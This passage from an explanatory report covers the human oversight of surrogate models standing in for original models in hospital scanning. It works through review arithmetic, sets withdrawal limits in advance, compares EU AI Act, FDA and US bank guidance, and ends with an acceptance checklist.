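Suppose the surrogate gets 200 of the 10,000 scans wrong each day, counting both inherited and created errors, and staff have time to review 500. If $E$ is the number of errors, $c$ the share of them among the reviewed cases and $d$ the share of those that reviewers catch, then

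$$\text{errors left} = E\,(1 - c\,d)$$

A random 5% of scans contains about 5% of the errors. The 5% that alarms flag can contain more, and the table uses an assumed share of 60%.

| Arrangement | Errors reviewers meet | Errors they catch | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5%, catch rate 70% | 10 | 7 | 193 |
| Random 5%, perfect reviewers | 10 | 10 | 190 |
| Targeted 5%, catch rate 70% | 120 | 84 | 116 |
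| Targeted 5%, catch rate 80% | 120 | 96 | 104 |
| Targeted 5% with 70% of the errors, catch rate 70% | 140 | 98 | 102 |
| Targeted 5%, catch rate 70%, surrogate makes half as many errors | 60 | 42 | 58 |

Targeting should come first. With random review, even perfect reviewers would catch only three more errors, and matching the targeted result would mean reviewing 6,000 scans a day instead of 500. Once targeting works, raising either $c$ or $d$ by ten percentage points helps about equally, though raising the lower one helps slightly more.

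Improving the surrogate can reduce errors more than improving either the reviewers or the targeting. Halving the surrogate's errors would leave 58 uncorrected, compared with 80 for perfect reviewers and 60 for perfect targeting. This assumes that $c$ and $d$ stay the same, which may be optimistic, because the errors that are easiest to fix in the surrogate may also be the easiest to flag.

Targeted review looks even better than random review when we also count the errors reviewers introduce. If they wrongly overrule 4% of the right answers they see, random review adds about 20 errors a day and removes 7, while targeted review adds about 15 and removes 84. A random sample is therefore better for measuring the error rate than for correcting individual cases, unless experts examine it with more care.

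The 60% figure needs checking. If it is right, 80 errors a day remain among the 9,500 unflagged scans, and a month's live sample should contain about 24 such errors. If experts find 70 in the sample, the alarms are missing far more errors than the hospitals assumed.

The hospitals should check the catch rate too, using planted errors.

### Deciding in advance what withdraws the surrogate

A team that has spent months on a surrogate will find reasons to excuse a bad week, so it should set the limits before seeing any live results. The hospitals might adopt these:

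| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| 24 or more disagreements in a week's 700 reruns | Run the original on every scan until someone finds the cause |
| One created error that could have killed or permanently injured a patient | Withdraw the surrogate for similar scans the same day |
| Share of scans that set off an alarm doubles | Check for a change in patients or equipment, and recalibrate |
| Original, scanner or recording method changes | Withdraw the surrogate until it passes its acceptance tests again |
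| Reviewers catch fewer than 60% of planted errors | Send the flagged scans to the original, and retrain the reviewers |

If the true disagreement rate is still 2%, the weekly count of disagreements will reach the limit of 24 by chance in about one week in a hundred. If the rate has doubled to 4%, the count will reach the limit in about four weeks out of five. A lower limit would reveal the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

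A named person needs the authority to act on these results without asking the team that built the surrogate. If the surrogate is withdrawn, that person should have the original model run on the cases handled since the last satisfactory check, so that the hospitals can contact patients who may have received a wrong result.

Withdrawal of a surrogate need not be permanent. The FDA's draft lists several responses when the evidence for a model is too weak: adding other evidence to the decision, testing more rigorously or adding training data, introducing controls, changing the modelling approach, and narrowing or rejecting the proposed use.

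### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and a surrogate could comply without anyone having compared it with its original. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but it does not require developers to measure how closely a surrogate matches its original.

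Neither article applies yet. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment to the act, the requirements for high-risk systems will take effect on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. The European Commission may limit some requirements, including Article 14, for products already covered by equally protective safety laws.

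Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing an original model with a surrogate could well count as such a change, so an institution that does this shouldn't rely on the exemption. Organisations must already take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

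In the United States, the official text that comes closest to addressing approximation is the FDA's November 2023 guidance on simulations of medical devices. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar on that guidance, explains its two main tests. Verification checks that the software solves the equations correctly and estimates the numerical error, which arises because a computer must divide time and space into steps. Validation compares the simulation's results with the real world.

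Numerical error is the kind of approximation error that arises when a simulation solves its equations, so it doesn't include the error an emulator makes in approximating the simulation. The FDA's speaker described a machine-learning model trained on a simulation's results as a hybrid and said the guidance covers only the simulation. The FDA advises developers of hybrids in general to assess the parts separately as far as possible and to consult the agency early.

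The FDA's draft guidance on drugs covers machine learning. It recommends comparing predictions with observed data not used in development, and testing people and AI together if a person will take part in the decision. Comparing predictions with observations measures a surrogate's total error, but doesn't separate errors inherited from the original model from those the surrogate added. The guidance is not binding, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), updated in October, still describes it as a draft.

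The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It recommends comparing outputs with real outcomes and setting performance thresholds. If a bank must use a model before validating it, the guidance recommends limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

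The guidance also mentions benchmarking a model against other models. A bank could benchmark a surrogate against the original model to measure approximation error, but the guidance does not specify a test for this. It excludes generative AI, and therefore most distilled language models.

| Text | Status | Does it address approximation error? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, only oversight in general |
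| FDA guidance on device simulations | Recommendations | Yes for the simulation's numerical error, no for an emulator of it |
| FDA draft on AI for drug decisions | Draft recommendations | Only as part of the total error |
| US bank guidance | Recommendations | Only if the bank chooses the original as a benchmark |

An institution could follow all four and still not know how often its surrogate's outputs differ from the original model's, so it has to add a test for this itself.

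### An acceptance checklist

The person who approves the surrogate should see written evidence for each item:

- **Purpose:** The statement names the decisions the surrogate may inform and those it may not.
- **Alternatives:** Someone has compared it with the original and, where outcomes exist, with a readable model.
- **Domain:** The limits cover both the surrogate and the original, and name the original's version.
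- **Fidelity:** Independent test cases match the intended use, and the results include small groups and the largest errors.
- **Accuracy:** Where outcomes exist, both models have been tested against them.
- **Alarms:** The builder has tried them on unfamiliar cases and counted how many they miss.
- **Conformal ranges:** The calibration cases are recent, passed the same filter as live cases and include enough people from each important group.
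- **Fallbacks:** Each alarm has one, with enough capacity for a bad day and a default for when it fails.
- **Live sample:** The original still runs, and someone reruns it on a fixed number of random cases each day.
- **Review:** Reviewers see the cases most likely to be wrong, can check them against other evidence, and have a measured catch rate.
- **Withdrawal:** The limits are numerical, and a named person outside the building team can enforce them.
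- **Appeals:** People affected by a decision know how to contest it, and someone can correct it.
- **Law:** A lawyer has checked which rules apply on the launch date and which will apply later.
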